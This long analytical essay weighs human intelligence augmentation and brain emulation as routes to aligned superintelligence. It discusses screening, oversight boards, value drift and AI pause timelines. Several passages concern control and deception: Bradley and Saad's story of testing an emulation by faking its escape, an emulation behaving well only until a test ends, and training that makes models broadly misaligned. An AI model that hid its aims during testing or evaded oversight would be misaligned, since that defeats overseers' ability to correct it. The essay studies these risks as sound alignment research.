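*Aligning Superintelligent Humans*, an essay about augmentation through brain implants, suggests that examiners could choose candidates with long careers helping others and a good understanding of their own minds, interview their friends and relatives, and look for signs of empathy in the candidates' faces and movements. The essay acknowledges that this would still mean trusting somebody to be good.

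A commenter on the essay thinks promises matter more than kindness, and that the best evidence would be a candidate's record of keeping promises at great personal sacrifice when she expected no reward. A merely kind person who became vastly more intelligent might decide that some other kind of being deserved the world's resources more than existing humans did. A person committed to protecting existing humans would have a reason to resist that conclusion. The essayist replied that killing people is unkind, so a kind mind would probably not do it. Whoever is right, the commenter's test has a practical advantage, because an ambitious candidate would find it much harder to fake twenty years of keeping such promises than to fake kindness in an interview.

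Both tests examine people before they have any power, but the essay describes ordinary people as bad at keeping their values stable once they are newly powerful. It expresses the hope that augmentation could help, because people who understand their own minds better can notice when their values start to change. But noticing may not be enough. A depressed man may badly want to enjoy his old hobbies again and not know how. The essay also describes an epilepsy patient who discovered that an electrode in her brain gave her erotic pleasure, and who kept pressing the button that activated it until she was neglecting everything else.

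Institutional checks could do more than screening to prevent people on the team from seizing power. If one candidate in a hundred would seize power given the chance, a team of a hundred would have a 63% chance of including at least one such person. A test that caught nine out of ten of them would cut this to about 10%. If nobody were screened, but any dangerous step needed approval from at least three members of a randomly chosen board of five, the chance that three or more of the five would seize power would be about one in 100,000.

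That calculation assumes that the board members go wrong independently. Benson-Tilsen's *HIA and X-risk part 2* (HIA stands for "human intelligence amplification") raises the possibility that the first augmented people would form a close community, make the same mistakes and stop checking one another. If the augmentation itself changed everyone's values in the same direction, a board of five would hardly be safer than one person. This is a good reason to raise intelligence slowly and to keep some unaugmented people on the board.

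### The case that humans are harder to align

Some opponents of the plan think augmented humans would be harder to align than AI. They point out that we already know people want power, status and pleasure. Intelligent people can hide their intentions for years, and many who behaved decently when they were weak have behaved badly once they had an army or a fortune. If society came to rely on a far more intelligent group, its future would depend on whether that group kept caring about everyone else.

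Opponents also think that people would have much less control over an augmented human than over an AI. The table compares the control possible in each case.

| What the supervisors want to do | With an AI model | With an augmented person |
|---|---|---|
| Follow its reasoning | Read the steps it writes down and inspect its internal activity | Ask, or use a brain scanner that gives crude readings and that the person can't fail to notice |
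| Control what it learns | Choose the training data | Choose a school, and hope the child doesn't conclude the opposite of what it teaches |
| Undo a bad change | Return to a saved version | Impossible |
| Repeat a success | Make an exact copy | Raise somebody else, who will turn out differently |
| Try another method | Train another model | Wait about twenty years for another child to grow up |
| Deal with a failure | Retrain it or switch it off | Persuade, dismiss or imprison the person |

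The last row raises a moral problem as well as a practical one. If a tenth of an augmented generation turned out to be brilliant and ruthless, a decent society couldn't get rid of them.

The designers of a genetic programme would have even less control, because they could choose only the child's genes. They would have to know how those genes affect character in people far more intelligent than anyone they could study. Opponents add that human values may not require a human brain, because people learn much of their morality through language, and AI models learn from the same language.

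### How good is our control over AI?

The table is broadly right about the tools AI developers have, but developers don't yet know how to use them to give a model the values they want. In an interview with Qureshi (2026), Owain Evans, director of the research group TruthfulAI, explains that apparently ordinary training can unexpectedly change a model's wider personality, values and goals. Training a model in one kind of bad behaviour can make it misaligned in many other ways. A company can therefore choose all of a model's training data and still fail to predict how the model will turn out. Evans's team is also investigating whether good behaviour might spread in the same way. If it does, that would help the opponents' case.

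The developers themselves don't seem to think they have solved the problem. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, explaining that the company's alignment and security weren't yet good enough for training its next generation of models. Anthropic can already do everything in the middle column of the table.

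Some of those abilities are also less useful than they look. Restoring a saved version helps only if somebody notices that the current one has gone wrong. Copying a model that seems safe also copies any flaw that the tests missed, whereas a hundred people with different upbringings are unlikely to share exactly the same flaw. People cannot be copied, which rules out duplicating a trustworthy researcher but also limits the harm a treacherous one can do. She is one person who needs sleep, while a treacherous AI might run as a million copies.

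The two sides also have different people in mind. The opponents' case is most convincing against creating millions of children more intelligent than any known human, whose characters nobody could observe until they had grown up. It is much weaker against slightly enhancing 100 people aged fifty whose colleagues have watched them for decades. Starting with a person of known good character could be worth more than being able to restore an earlier version of a mind that nobody understands.

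### Benson-Tilsen's case for augmentation

Benson-Tilsen has argued both sides of the question. His *HIA and X-risk part 1* (November 2025) gives reasons to think that augmentation would make a catastrophe from AI less likely. The simplest has the same form as Kahane and Savulescu's reply about serotonin. He thinks that making humanity less intelligent wouldn't reduce the risk, and that it would be a remarkable coincidence if the present level of intelligence were the best one, so more intelligence would probably help.

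Benson-Tilsen also agrees with Persson and Savulescu that it is easier to do harm than good. Anyone with a knife can cut a patient open, but surgery requires knowing where to cut and what to do next. Persson and Savulescu concluded from this that greater cognitive power is dangerous. Benson-Tilsen concludes that doing good takes more ideas than doing harm, so extra intelligence should help people trying to do good more than it helps people trying to do harm.

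The right conclusion seems to depend on how hard the harm is to cause now. If people can already cause it, making them more intelligent adds little to the danger and may help someone find a defence. Benson-Tilsen sees AI this way, because he thinks that companies are on course to build a lethal system and that nobody knows how to build a safe one. If the harm is still too difficult for most people who want to cause it, extra intelligence could remove the main thing stopping them. Engineered viruses are closer to this second case. The same enhancement could therefore reduce the danger from AI and increase the danger from engineered viruses.

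Benson-Tilsen expects that more intelligent AI researchers would also see the danger more clearly. He thinks sufficiently intelligent researchers would react to an unsafe superintelligence the way you would react to a needle that you were told had just been in a patient with HIV. You would pull your arm away, although you can't see the virus, because you understand what it does. He admits that clever people can talk themselves into false beliefs, but thinks this is harder when the danger seems concrete and close.

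### What if everybody can have it?

In January 2026 Benson-Tilsen followed this with *HIA and X-risk part 2*, a list of every reason he could think of why augmentation might make things worse. He doesn't believe all of them, but writes that some give him "real pause".

He assumes throughout that anyone can have the treatment, so supporters can't answer an objection by promising to enhance only good people. He thinks restricting access would be largely infeasible and ethically fraught. He expects augmentation to come mainly from choosing or editing the genes of future children, and parents already use embryo screening to reduce the risk of disease, so society has a strong interest in equal access. He also wants to give his own side a harder test, because the case for augmentation is stronger if it reduces the danger even when everyone can have it.

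In Benson-Tilsen's account, open access to enhancement would speed up AI more than alignment, because it would produce many fairly clever people and alignment mainly needs a few extraordinary ones. Research that makes AI more powerful offers plenty of experiments, and many people can work on it separately. Alignment research offers far fewer experiments, and a newcomer has to understand most of the earlier failures before she can contribute. AI companies also pay well, so augmented graduates may go to work for them.

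A small team that already has a contract to work on alignment avoids most of this problem. A whole population would also avoid most of it if governments had already banned the dangerous research and could enforce the ban. Benson-Tilsen suggests that they might not be able to enforce one, because the theoretical groundwork for new kinds of AI needs only ordinary computers and conversation, which makes it hard to regulate. Open access also has an advantage over a closed team, because if everyone becomes more capable, the majority can still restrain a minority that behaves badly, whereas a small augmented group might outwit everybody else.

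### More capable but not wiser

Benson-Tilsen defines intelligence as the ability to solve problems that are hard because of the thinking they require. In principle this includes wisdom, good judgement and even empathy as a skill, but not kindness, agreeableness or conscientiousness. He doesn't think those last three traits matter less, and he suggests it might be good to let people change them in themselves, but he worries about coercion. In practice, he expects augmentation to raise IQ, because measurable traits are much easier to increase.

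The objection in his list that comes closest to Persson and Savulescu's starts with a hypothetical three-year-old who suddenly gains the strength of an adult. She wouldn't do much damage if she also gained an adult's self-control, but without it the result would be disastrous. Humanity already has technologies powerful enough to destroy it, so making people more capable without making them wiser might be disastrous too.

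The analogy is good, but it supports a different remedy from the one Persson and Savulescu proposed. The child doesn't want to hurt anyone. She breaks her brother's arm because she is briefly angry and can't stop herself, or because she doesn't know how strong she is. She lacks judgement and self-control, so more sympathy might help only a little. If augmented researchers are like her, a drug that made them care more about strangers wouldn't solve the problem.

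Benson-Tilsen had already given a partial answer in his earlier essay. He argued that wisdom and judgement are difficult cognitive tasks, and that even good values depend on understanding, so greater intelligence should help with all of them. This resembles Carter and Gordon's view that cognitive enhancement, properly understood, includes wisdom, and it has the same weakness, which is that a treatment designed to raise test scores may improve only the abilities that the tests measure. Benson-Tilsen lists patience, humility and the habit of looking for flaws in one's own ideas among the traits that alignment research needs and that depend less on IQ. If a researcher has too little of these traits, improving her mathematical ability may only lead her to wrong conclusions sooner.

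A commenter on *HIA and X-risk part 2* offered some evidence against the hopeful view. The commenter first estimated that about eleven million people are more intelligent than someone with an IQ of 145, and later lowered this to roughly six or seven million. The commenter argued that almost none of them are trying to do anything about the danger from AI. Ten years ago they might not have heard of it, but that no longer explains their inaction, so intelligence seems to have surprisingly little to do with seeing which problems matter most. A reply, apparently from Benson-Tilsen, calls this "probably my most salient crux", the question most likely to change his mind.

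The argument assumes that the danger is real and that people who understood it would leave their current work to address it. Many of those millions may have considered the danger and disagreed, or they may be oncologists who reasonably think they should keep treating cancer. The objection is also stronger against open access than against a selected team, because a more intelligent population might still ignore the problem, while the team's members would already have chosen to work on it. But being willing to work on alignment doesn't make a person wise enough to know when she has failed, which Yudkowsky and Soares's proposal requires.

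### Could selecting for intelligence change character?

Augmentation might also change people's motives by accident. One participant in the online discussion *People who want genius superbabies* compares a child chosen for high IQ to an AI model with amazing test scores and an unpleasant manner. Genetic scores may be unable to measure kindness or wisdom, so parents who selected for intelligence could reduce either trait in their children without realizing it.

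Another participant replies that the known correlations between IQ and personality are small, usually below 0.3. If the correlation with some trait were 0.25, a child four standard deviations above the mean in intelligence would on average be only one standard deviation from the mean in that trait, a mild difference that people might notice.

A small change in the average can still matter at the extremes. In the earlier example, 32 people in a million had enough of a destructive trait to be dangerous. Suppose that the trait has a correlation of only 0.1 with intelligence, and that a thousand researchers each reach seven standard deviations above average in intelligence. They would average 0.7 standard deviations higher on the destructive trait, and about 480 in a million such people would be dangerous. The chance that the team included at least one dangerous person would rise from 3% to 38%.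 If the correlation were −0.1 instead, the chance would fall to about 0.1%.

The Swedish data on charity and crime suggest that intelligence probably correlates with good behavior, at least among ordinary people. Nobody knows whether the correlation holds at the levels of intelligence augmented humans might reach. It would be sensible to study the most intelligent people alive before relying on it.

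### A call to pay for moral enhancement

In *New cause area*, Benson-Tilsen, writing as TsviBT (2026), asked effective altruists, who try to find the most useful ways to do good, to take augmentation seriously. Riccardo Zucco replied in March 2026 that people should fear unaligned superintelligent humans as much as unaligned AI, and perhaps more, because emotion and tribal loyalty drive humans. He therefore wanted any augmentation research to "prioritize and fund moral enhancement", by which he meant more compassion and fewer cognitive biases.

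Zucco wanted this pursued in parallel with the cognitive research. But he also proposed what he called "bundling", in which a charity would offer free cognitive enhancement to anyone who also accepted a moral upgrade. He admitted that this raised hard questions about paternalism and who would define a moral improvement.

If a charity required people to accept a moral upgrade along with the cognitive treatment, its condition would be easier to defend than a state's, because people who disliked it could pay for the treatment elsewhere. For the same reason, it would give little protection. Rich people who wanted to keep their motives would buy the treatment themselves, and those who accepted the moral upgrade would mostly be people who couldn't afford to do so.

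Benson-Tilsen is wary of anything that lets the powerful choose other people's characters. In the same discussion, he suggests an international rule against governments forcing particular personality traits on their subjects, and he would oppose any work to improve a genetic score for obedience. He concedes that scores for desirable traits might overlap a little with obedience, which would make that line hard to draw. *The principle of genomic liberty* asserts that parents have a right to choose their children's genomes freely, with some possible exceptions. A law that allowed parents to select for intelligence only if they also selected for agreeableness would conflict with that right.

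### Is there enough time?

Augmented researchers can help build aligned superintelligence only if they are ready to work before superintelligence arrives. Adults could start soonest, but Benson-Tilsen's overview gives two or three standard deviations as an optimistic upper limit on what gene editing could add to an adult's intelligence. By adulthood, many of the relevant genes are inactive, and the brain has passed the periods when it learns most easily. A researcher already four standard deviations above average might still reach seven, which is Benson-Tilsen's target. He expects genetic changes before birth to be the main route, but those children would have to grow up before they could do the research.

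A pessimistic schedule takes 40 to 50 years: 15 to 30 to develop the genetic methods and make them widely available, about 20 for the children to reach adulthood, and some more for them to solve the problem. Benson-Tilsen thinks that with $200 million to $1 billion, scientists could plausibly have the methods ready in 5 to 10 years. He expects the children to become active researchers after 15 to 20 years, since von Neumann was making important contributions to mathematics at about 20. By his figures, the first children could start work between about 2046 and 2056.

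Some funding exists. In *SFF's HSEE grant round*, TsviBT (2026) invited researchers to propose projects on topics ranging from chromosome engineering to ethics and governance. But even Benson-Tilsen's schedule is very slow compared with AI progress. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that augmented researchers couldn't win a race against companies that might build superintelligence within six years, so they want the race to stop first.

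There is now a good deal of support for slowing AI down, though not for stopping it. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,386 employees of AI companies, asked the US government in July to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of AI development. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) called for laws that would slow development but described stopping or pausing it as "both infeasible and undesirable". Amodei doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, and he believes companies can build it safely.

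His measures would add very little time compared with how long augmentation would take. Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Using its own model, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that this delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because the rest of Anthropic's research continues (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*).

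Amodei also proposes that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help develop the next one. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's forecasting model to estimate how long this would delay superintelligence. The delay is short because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Even on Benson-Tilsen's fastest schedule, the augmented researchers would need a delay almost sixty times as long.

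Lifland's group wants AI companies to pause research as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international slowdown. It thinks making the risk very small will take many years, which is closer to the time augmentation would need. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the present race to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where slowing down a little isn't enough because you don't know where the edge is. An international agreement won't be easy, though, since China has called the American proposals a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*.

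Benson-Tilsen replies that nobody should be very confident that AI will arrive soon, although he wrote this before the acceleration that Amodei describes. He also replies that a pause can't last forever, so humanity will still need a way out of it. The table gives the chance of a disaster before the augmented researchers finish, assuming that governments agree to a pause, that the pause has a fixed chance of collapsing each year, and that a collapse leads to disaster.

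| Yearly chance of collapse | They finish in 25 years | In 40 years | In 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 22% | 33% | 39% |
| 5% | 72% | 87% | 92% |
| 10% | 93% | 98.5% | 99.5% |

Finishing ten years sooner makes a real difference if the pause is fairly stable. If the pause is fragile, the researchers will almost certainly be too late on any of these schedules, and people who want to reduce the danger should put most of their effort into the pause. Benson-Tilsen agrees that the pause is the top priority, but he estimates that even if AI is likely to come quickly, having a way out in 40 years instead of 50 would reduce extinction risk by roughly a percentage point.

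### Conditions for a team and for a population

Sequencing would be a bad rule for the research team. If waiting for a moral treatment added ten years to a forty-year project, a pause with a 1% yearly chance of collapse would have a 39% chance of failing before the project finished, instead of 33%. The wait would be worth it only if the treatment reduced the danger from the team by more than that, and the team is already small, carefully chosen and closely watched. The case for sequencing is stronger for a whole population, because millions of augmented people would include some dangerous ones and nobody could watch them all. But if the moral treatment never arrived, Benson-Tilsen's majority would never get better at restraining the people who misuse technology.

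Bundling cognitive enhancement with motivational change would be easy to impose on a hundred volunteers, who could reasonably accept it as a condition of an unusually dangerous job. But examiners would have chosen these people for their good motives, which the treatment would then alter. A drug that made a researcher more trusting or more reluctant to cause distress might stop her from reporting a colleague who was hiding a fatal flaw in the design. Until a treatment has a long record of improving people who are already decent, giving it to the team would probably add more risk than it removed.

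Across a population, the bundle would mostly apply to embryos, and current genetic scores predict character too weakly for it to work. In the earlier example, selecting equally for intelligence and agreeableness increased the number of people who were both dangerous and highly intelligent. Better scores might change this, but they would also help governments breed people for obedience.

Screening suits a team of adults, whose past behavior, such as whether they kept promises, shows their character. Embryos have no such record, but the institution could screen people augmented as embryos when they applied to join it at 20 or 25. Anyone could then have the treatment, as Benson-Tilsen wants, but only people of proven character could help build a superintelligence. Many augmented people would remain outside the institution, so this would be safe only if the ban on building superintelligence elsewhere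 held. Screening a whole population before treatment would be far worse, because examiners would wrongly reject millions of harmless people, and whoever appointed the examiners would decide which families became more intelligent.

Parallel pursuit restricts nobody and delays nothing, so it can be combined with screening the team and open access for everyone else. But it would not protect anyone until the research on motives succeeded. That research might help the team sooner if it focused on detecting whether a person's judgement or loyalties are changing as her intelligence rises, which is what the team most needs. Scientists could begin now by following ordinary people who suddenly gain a great deal of power and asking those who knew them before what has changed.

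## Emulated humans as a route to superintelligence

An augmented child would take about twenty years to grow up, and nobody could copy her or return her to an earlier state. Emulation could remove these limits. An emulation is a computer simulation of a particular person's brain, detailed enough to think and act as that person would. If engineers could emulate one trustworthy alignment researcher, they could run many copies of her, perhaps much faster than a living person thinks. The copies might work out how to build an aligned superintelligence, or a copy might gradually become one.

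### How to emulate a brain

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) divides brain emulation into three tasks. First, scientists record the activity of a living brain to learn how its cells respond to one another. Second, after death, they preserve the brain with chemicals, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick, and image each slice with an electron microscope. Software then traces the neurons from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes, to produce a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which. Third, programmers simulate the neurons, link them according to the map, attach the model to a simulated or robotic body, and compare its behaviour with the original's.

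Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish an emulation from a simulation, which produces the right behaviour without reproducing the processes that caused it. A language model trained on a woman's diary might imitate her style well. But if you asked it about a childhood holiday she never wrote about, it would probably make something up. An emulation of her would remember the holiday, or report that it couldn't.

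### The state of the science in late 2026

The largest brain anyone has completely mapped is a male fruit fly's. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced the map in September 2026. It covers the brain and nerve cord, which together have about 166,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, or half a million times as many.

Fly brains are also the largest that anyone has simulated from a complete map. An earlier map by the FlyWire project covers 139,255 neurons and over 50 million connections in a female fly. According to Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026), the company Eon Systems used a model of this size in March to control a simulated body, which walked and groomed its antennae. The model can't form memories because nothing in it changes with experience.

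Patrick Mineault, a neuroscientist, denies that anyone has uploaded a fly. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026), he explains that a connectome records how many connections run from one neuron to another, but not how strong each connection is, how long a signal takes to cross it, or the electrical properties of the neurons themselves. Modellers have to guess these values or fit them to data. One well-known fly model reproduced some simple behaviours even though it gave every neuron the same properties and multiplied every connection by a single number found by trial and error.

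However, realistic behaviour is weak evidence of a faithful copy. In *The digital sphinx*, Tuthill and colleagues (2026) linked a worm's connectome to a simulated fly body and trained an artificial neural network to translate the worm's motor signals into leg movements. Although worms have no legs, the simulated fly walked very realistically.

A better test is to compare activity inside the model with activity inside the animal. *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动* (Xu Yue, 2026) describes a model that links a fly's nerve cells to each of its 96 leg muscles. When researchers prompted the virtual fly to turn, some of its neurons were active in patterns similar to those in living flies making similar movements.

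Nobody has faithfully emulated even the worm *C. elegans*, whose wiring scientists have known for nearly forty years. Researchers interviewed in the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* say there is no consensus on how much detail an emulation needs, and the article puts a complete map of the mouse brain 10 to 15 years away. The largest mapped piece of human brain that Zanichelli and colleagues report is about a cubic millimetre, and only 104 of its neurons have been fully checked. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* says human emulation is a matter of "when, not if", but is probably a few decades away.

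### The argument from inheritance

The case for emulating people is that a good copy of a person would start with that person's values. The 2025 proposal *Alignment as uploading with more steps* calls this an existence proof for alignment. If a woman's emulation wanted what she wants and ran ten times as fast, it could achieve more than she can while sharing her aims. A more capable agent can therefore be aligned with a less capable one.

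The proposal's author is confident that a typical emulation would care at least a little about the person it was copied from, enough that if it became all-powerful, it would protect her instead of taking her apart for raw materials. The author also makes a stronger claim, that an emulation could be almost perfectly aligned with its original, and thinks this is roughly true of some people but not others.

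An exact copy of a person can still have different interests from the original. Suppose a man is devoted to his wife. His emulation is equally devoted to her, but only one of them can go home to her. The author accepts that desires like this, which refer to a particular person in a particular place, make alignment harder. An emulation might also turn against an original who made it work constantly for nothing.

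The bigger problem is that alignment with one person doesn't imply alignment with everyone else. The author accepts this too, and says the proposal concerns one person at a time because there is no single set of "human values" to aim at. A commenter on the proposal describes a charming executive who seemed to place no value on other people. A perfect emulation of him would be perfectly aligned with him and dangerous to everyone else. This is Persson and Savulescu's worry about greater powers in the wrong hands, and making emulations more accurate wouldn't address it.

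One proposed safeguard is to emulate more than ten people, and eventually perhaps everyone, so that the decent ones can band together against the others. That might work if they all have similar power and notice the danger in time, but it would work much less well if many of them were copies of the same person. A five-person board for approving dangerous steps would add almost no safety if all five were recent copies of one person, because they would probably all decide the same way.

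### Copies with small mistakes

The first threat to inherited values is an imperfect copy. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 analysis, distinguishes the rules by which neurons pass on signals from those by which they change. Scientists understand signalling fairly well. They know much less about how connections strengthen, weaken, grow and disappear over hours and days, because the methods that show connections in enough detail destroy the tissue.

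An emulation whose connections never changed might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but it couldn't learn, so it would be useless for research that takes years. An emulation whose connections changed by slightly wrong rules might be worse. The analysis compares it to someone who has taken a drug for a long time and is recognizably the same person, but learns differently and has a somewhat different personality. A small error in an emulation's serotonin system could affect every decision it made, much as one dose of citalopram seemed to change how people weighed pain against money.

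*Alignment as uploading with more steps* proposes training an AI to imitate someone, which might let engineers avoid scanning. The model would predict a person's actions from recordings of her brain. The recordings would become increasingly out of date as training went on, so that the model had to work out what she would do instead of detecting a choice she had already made.

Yudkowsky has warned that an actress who can predict exactly what you will do has to be smarter than you. Training a model to predict a person might therefore produce a clever predictor with aims of its own. The proposal's author accepts this argument but thinks enough brain data could make a faithful simulation the easiest way to predict well. As a precaution, the author would train the model from scratch, so that a failed model probably wouldn't be much smarter than a human. Even if this works, the original argument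 loses some of its appeal, because engineers would have to show that the model had acquired the person's values and hadn't just learned to predict the person's behaviour.

### Competition between minds

Values can also change across a population even if every individual keeps hers. Suppose engineers scan a hundred people. One of them likes working without holidays and doesn't mind being copied, so her copies double in number every year. The other 99 are choosier, and their numbers grow by 10% a year. After ten years there are 1,024 copies of the first woman and about 257 of everyone else. Nobody has changed her mind, but the first woman's share has gone from 1% to 80%, which is enough to outvote everyone else if emulations can vote.

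Employers would have good reasons to favour people like her, and they might also prefer emulations that had modified themselves. The commenter who described the executive imagines one company that uses faithful human emulations and a rival that gives its minds a working memory of a million items, compared with about seven for a person. The rival's minds would be much better at the work and much less human. The proposal's author hopes that laws against reckless modification would stop the rival, or that emulations would find a way to improve themselves safely. Both hopes depend on the careful emulations gaining enough power to set the rules early enough.

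### A thousand years in one

Value drift is change over time in what an agent cares about, in directions it would not have endorsed earlier. Speed makes this problem much more urgent. A mind running at a thousand times human speed experiences a year in under nine hours, and would work for 38 years during its supervisor's two-week holiday.

Suppose each year of experience brings a 1% chance of a serious change in values that the person would earlier have rejected. The table shows what happens in one calendar year.

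| Speed | Experience in a year | Experience between monthly checks | Chance of serious drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 1 year | 1 month | 1% |
| 5 times human | 5 years | 5 months | 5% |
| 100 times | 100 years | 8 years | 63% |
| 1,000 times | 1,000 years | 83 years | Over 99.99% |

The 1% is only an illustration, since nobody has lived even 130 years. If the true figure were 0.01%, the chance of drift at the highest speed would still be nearly 10% in the first year.

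Supervisors could pause the emulation after every year of experience and examine it. If each examination took a week, the emulation would get through about fifty years of experience per calendar year instead of a thousand. Even at that speed, it would do in a year what takes a human researcher a career.

Hardware may limit the danger anyway. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that one emulation would need about 20,000 of today's advanced AI chips and could run at up to five times human speed. The chips have to exchange signals after every tenth of a millisecond of simulated time, and at more than a hundred times human speed this communication would take up the whole interval. At $2 per chip per hour, one emulation would cost $40,000 an hour. A thousand emulations would use about half of the AI chips the paper projects for the end of 2026. Running emulations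 a thousand times faster than people would therefore require very different machines or a much simpler model of the brain, and simplifying the model could introduce the mistakes described above.

The proposal's author expects an emulation to drift away from its original unless someone works to prevent it, and thinks near-perfect alignment would probably decay into the weaker kind, or worse. But in the discussion, the author says that people usually endorse the ways their values change. A commenter replies that this is to be expected, because people judge the change by the values they ended up with.

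The commenter is right that a person's later approval proves little. With an emulation, though, supervisors could ask the earlier self by saving a copy on the first day, waking it after the emulation has had fifty years of experience, and showing it what its successor wants. This would be a good test for drift in motivation, and it is impossible with a living person. The saved copy could still be mistaken. Someone scanned in 1800 might have been horrified to learn that her successor wanted women to vote, so her objection should start an investigation instead of settling the matter. The supervisors would also have to decide what to do with the saved copy afterward.

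### Changing motives in software

Emulation would remove some practical obstacles to moral enhancement. An ordinary drug trial needs about 400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, because people differ so much. If researchers could run two identical copies of one woman and alter only one, they would know that any consistent difference came from the alteration. They could put both copies through the same temptation a thousand times without either remembering the last attempt. If the altered copy became kinder but could no longer stand up to a bully, they could discard the change.

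Researchers could also test treatments on emulations of dangerous people whom ordinary trials would probably miss. If one would-be mass murderer agreed to a scan, they could try hundreds of treatments on copies of him, although one that worked on him might fail on someone else.

To alter an emulation's motives, researchers would still have to know which of trillions of connections to change. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* doubts that they would understand the effects of altering a human mind any better than those of altering an AI. They would also have to decide which motives are better, and testing more copies cannot settle whether it is wrong to push the man off the footbridge. An emulation that suspected it was being tested could also behave well until the test ended.

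The same tools would give whoever owned the computer more power over a person than any government has had. Another commenter on the 2025 proposal fears that people could run many emulations on private servers and do whatever they liked to them without being detected. The commenter argues that governments treat citizens decently partly because citizens can rise up, but an emulation can't rise up against someone who can pause it. Sparrow's objection to living under another person's power would apply to every moment of an emulation's life. The proposal's author replies that the first emulations could help write laws against such abuse, which makes the choice of whom to emulate first even more important.

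### Emma and the ten wrongs

Every test on an emulated human may also be an experiment on a person. *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) explores this through a story set in 2080. A company, OpenMind, scans the brains of thousands of volunteers and combines the scans into one emulation, Emma. She is incoherent at first, then resembles a person dreaming, and finally becomes as capable as a normal adult.

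OpenMind then aligns her. It lets her believe she has escaped into the real world, to see whether she will copy herself or attack her enemies. If she does, it erases her memory, adjusts her brain and tries again. It links unwanted thoughts to fear and stress until she stops having them. It also makes her averse to reflecting on her own values. One stage takes ten million years of her experience, and a later stage, with many copies, takes ten billion.

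Bradley and Saad count ten wrongs in this story. OpenMind creates Emma for its own purposes, destroys many versions of her, makes her suffer, deceives her, brainwashes her, spies on her, exploits her labour, confines her, stunts her abilities and gives her no political voice. They argue that several of these wrongs are also standard safety measures. For example, a test of how Emma would behave when free works only if she wrongly believes she is free. They don't think that aligning such a being ethically is impossible.

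The obvious remedies do little to justify OpenMind's treatment of Emma. It could save her old versions instead of deleting them, but it would then create even more people with no plan for looking after them. It could give her enough pleasure to outweigh her suffering, but having supported a colleague's pay rise doesn't justify punching her. It could make Emma enjoy being used, but Bradley and Saad reply that OpenMind can't build her with those desires from the start, so it would have to produce them through the same training that needs justifying. Her consent has the same problem, because the process that produces it begins before she can give it.

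Emma is unusual, though, because she is a blend of thousands of people. An emulation of one woman would remember agreeing to the scan, and she might have agreed to the tests as well. People who join a placebo trial consent to being misled about what is in the pill, so she could perhaps consent in advance to some deception. If she already had good values, OpenMind would also have much less reason to brainwash her.

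This helps with consent but leaves some problems unsolved. Unlike a patient in a placebo trial, a copy in a sealed computer can't leave. A copy that has lived for a year may also have made friends and started a novel, and it might reasonably feel that its original's consent doesn't entitle anyone to delete it.

Bradley and Saad think it would be unreasonable, on present evidence, to give less than a 1% chance that Emma has interests like an ordinary human's, though some people will doubt that an emulation could feel anything. Even at 1%, ten billion years of testing means 100 million expected years of a person's life, or more than a million lives of eighty years. Researchers who tried a thousand changes on copies for one year each would risk only ten expected years. That seems possible to justify if the changes are mild and the copies are comfortable, but hard if the researchers deliberately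 frighten them.

### Which condition fits?

Emulation might be safer if the authorities screened the people to be scanned, altered an emulation's motives before letting it run at full speed, or barred emulations from modifying themselves later.

Screening candidates seems the best place to start. It uses evidence from a whole human life, and it doesn't harm a copy. It also matters more here than with augmented researchers, because one mistake could be copied a million times. One proposal is to select the first few batches for philosophical competence. A commenter objects that philosophers are unusually likely to be atheists, so religious people might not accept the group as representing them. Choosing people with different beliefs would help with this and make a shared blind spot less likely. But screening can't show what even a decent person will want after 500 years.

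Altering an emulation's motives before enhancing it is the closest equivalent to bundling. The alteration would be easier to test than any drug, but it weakens the main reason for using emulations, which is that we know roughly what a decent human being is like. An emulation with edited motives is a new kind of mind with no record of good behaviour, and establishing one would require the tests that Bradley and Saad object to. Altering motives makes more sense as a correction, for instance if the emulation is more irritable than the original person was and that person would want this fixed.

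A ban on later self-modification would allow an emulation greater speed only if her motives were left alone, which is the reverse of requiring that they be altered. It would slow the race towards less human minds. But it wouldn't stop drift through ordinary experience, since a mind changes as it learns. An absolute ban would also prevent the emulation from becoming a superintelligence. Building in an aversion to self-reflection, as OpenMind does, would be a crude way to enforce the ban and might stop her from noticing that something had gone wrong. A better rule would let her propose changes but require that they first be tested on a consenting copy and approved by other people and by a saved version of herself.

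Rules like these work only if they cover every computer that can run an emulation. At first, each emulation would need thousands of chips, so inspectors could probably find the computers running it. If somebody later compressed an emulation to fit on a few machines, enforcement would become much harder.

### Would the research speed up ordinary AI?

Emulation research could also increase the danger before it produced any emulations. To copy a person who can learn, scientists would have to discover a great deal about how brains learn. AI companies could use those discoveries long before anyone had copied the rest of her, including whatever makes her kind. Investors are already putting money into AI inspired by the brain. Deutscher (2026), in *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos*, reports on one company developing it.

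*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that spending $100 million on emulation would bring advanced AI forward by only about a day, because neuroscience contributes little to AI progress and this spending would be a small part of neuroscience. The estimate is less reassuring about a successful project than a typical one, because a project that came close to emulating a person would have learned far more about the brain than neuroscience has so far. Mapping the brain's wiring without working out how it learns would reveal less that could help AI developers, but the resulting emulation couldn't form new long-term memories.

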